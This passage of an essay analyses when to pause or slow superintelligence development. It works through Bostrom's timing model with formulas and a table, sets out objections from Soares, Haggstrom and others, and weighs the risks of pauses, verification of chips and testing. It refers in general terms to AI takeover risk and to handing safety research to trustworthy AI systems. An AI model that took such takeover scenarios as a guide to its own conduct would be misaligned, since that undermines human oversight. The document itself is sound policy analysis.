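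Nate Soares, who heads the AI safety institute MIRI, objects from the other side and would prefer a complete shutdown. He doubts that the plan would work as written, because people using AI to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, though he thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades governments to order a shutdown. The project replies that a complete shutdown would be hard to agree on and unstable. Greenblatt thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, because a partial or clumsy version would still help.

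According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a company with a lead of only a few months should usually keep going until its AI systems are just capable enough to take over the safety research, and then use its lead to pause. Pausing earlier, when it first doubts that it could control more capable systems, would reduce the risk along the way but leave less time for the most important step, making sure that the systems taking over the research are trustworthy. The same reasoning applies in the example of the hazard and its defence, where a pause at the start achieved nothing and a later one helped.

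### What waiting costs

The most serious objection to delay is that people will die of illnesses that superintelligent AI could have cured. Bostrom (2026) makes this objection most carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of ageing and disease, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

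Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if rejuvenation medicine permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, launching still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

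These are break-even points for a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom doesn't think people should accept these risks when they could wait for a safer launch. His next model allows waiting. Before the launch, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs what people lose by dying in the meantime.

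His assumptions imply a rule for when to stop waiting. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(0.025 − 0.0007) / (k + 0.025)

where 0.025 and 0.0007 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which the risk shrinks. For a 10 per cent fall each year, k is 0.105 and the result is 19 per cent. The table combines this threshold with waiting times from Bostrom's paper.

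| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research goes at a moderate speed. It is short if the research goes very fast, because the work is soon done, and also if it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. With no safety progress at all, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, unless the risk is close to 99 per cent, in which case it is never to launch.

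The thresholds are high partly because of how Bostrom models death. He assumes a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which gives the right average lifespan but implies that 2.5 per cent of the world's people die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent, because most people alive are young or middle-aged. His model therefore overstates the deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of about three. If the formula uses 0.75 per cent and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is roughly a decade instead of eight months.

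Other assumptions matter just as much. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before it, the best wait for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, waiting becomes less attractive again. Old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours speed.

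In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, one of the people whose interests the model counts, and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument also leaves out everyone not yet born. Someone who counts future generations would accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

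Even if we count only people alive today, the estimates don't clearly favour haste. A year's delay causes the deaths of about 0.75 per cent of them, or 2.5 per cent on Bostrom's assumption. If Greenblatt's guesses are roughly right, and half of the difference between his plans is due to time, a year lowers the risk of a takeover by 3.4 percentage points on average. A takeover might not kill everyone, which would make the delay less valuable, and the first year is probably worth more than the tenth. These numbers are too uncertain to settle the matter, but a delay of a year or two could plausibly prevent more deaths than it causes.

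A slowdown need not withhold every benefit either. Under *AI 2040*, companies would keep selling AI systems, and the economy would grow extremely fast while the governments held superintelligence back. Doctors and biologists could use the models that already exist. Bostrom expects such systems to lower death rates only slowly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. But researchers could run many of those trials during a delay, so it would not postpone all medical progress by its full length.

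### Pausing near the end

The same paper contains a more optimistic argument for a short pause. Before anyone has built AGI, safety researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the actual system in controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI arrives. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years.

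Bostrom calculated the best pause for eight scenarios that differ in how far away AGI is and how fast safety research goes. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best pause ranges from none to 1.3 years. At 80 per cent, it ranges from three and a half months to 6.3 years. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many of the scenarios it would be better for AGI to arrive sooner than expected, so that faster safety research could begin, provided that the developers then waited before using it widely.

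Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause relies on developers being able to stop when they would lose the most by stopping. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, and rival laboratories may be closer still, so several competitors might catch up during a year-long pause. Bostrom thinks company leaders or governments could choose the length of the pause, but that competition makes the arrival date of AGI harder to change. That competition would continue after AGI arrived, however. His plan would be much safer if developers agreed on the pause before any of them had AGI.

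### Rivals, spare chips and wasted time

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. The work could continue elsewhere, perhaps in secret or by less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Countries that signed an agreement might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.

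These are good reasons against a long pause by one company or country alone. A leader can slow down for about as long as its lead without falling behind, which for an AI company probably means months. A longer delay needs an agreement that the parties can check. Checking may be easier for AI than for biology, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of special chips. Under *AI 2040*, America and China would know where the large concentrations of chips are, and auditors would inspect the data centres. The plan's weak point is that a small laboratory might discover a method that needs far fewer chips. Its defenders reply that most progress in methods also comes from large experiments, and that the plan would restrict such research too. The first point may be true of current methods, but nobody can be sure about future ones.

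A pause can also lead to a sudden advance when it ends. If developers stop training larger models while chip makers keep producing chips, the developers will have far more computing power when they resume. If that power doubles every year during a three-year pause, the first model trained afterwards could use eight times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in three smaller steps and learned something at each. Bostrom adds that they might also resume with much better algorithms, and that the world would have had less practice living with weaker systems.

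This would make a delay less useful, but it would still have some value. The respirators, factories and rules that people created in the meantime would remain. Developers could also resume in steps, with limits on how much larger each new model may be. Chip makers might produce fewer chips if their customers could not use them for training. The *AI 2040* agreement covers chips as well as models, and includes destroying newer chips as a last resort. However, a government would have to trust its rival a great deal to accept switches that could disable its own data centres.

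The objection that people would waste the time is harder to answer, because the pauses in flu research did not settle the main dispute. Bostrom warns that a pause could produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real danger. A pause that comes too early might look pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it matters. A pause could also last too long, because nobody was willing to end it or because governments had built a powerful system of control to enforce it. While it lasted, people would remain exposed to the misuse of existing AI and to other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.

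One reply is to decide beforehand how to use the time and what evidence would end the pause. Bostrom modelled a version of this in which the developer does not know whether its system's initial risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between, and runs another test each time safety research has reduced the risk by a further fifth. A system with a 95 per cent risk fails a test 95 per cent of the time, and one with a 5 per cent risk fails 5 per cent of the time. The tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

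In one scenario, testing raised the average time to launch from 3.9 years to five and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In another, the developer launched two years sooner with tests than without them, at a slightly higher average risk, because it no longer had to treat every system as if it might be among the worst. Tests could thus shorten a pause as well as lengthen it. They help only if the developer is willing to act on a failure, which would be hard for a company with a rival a few months behind.
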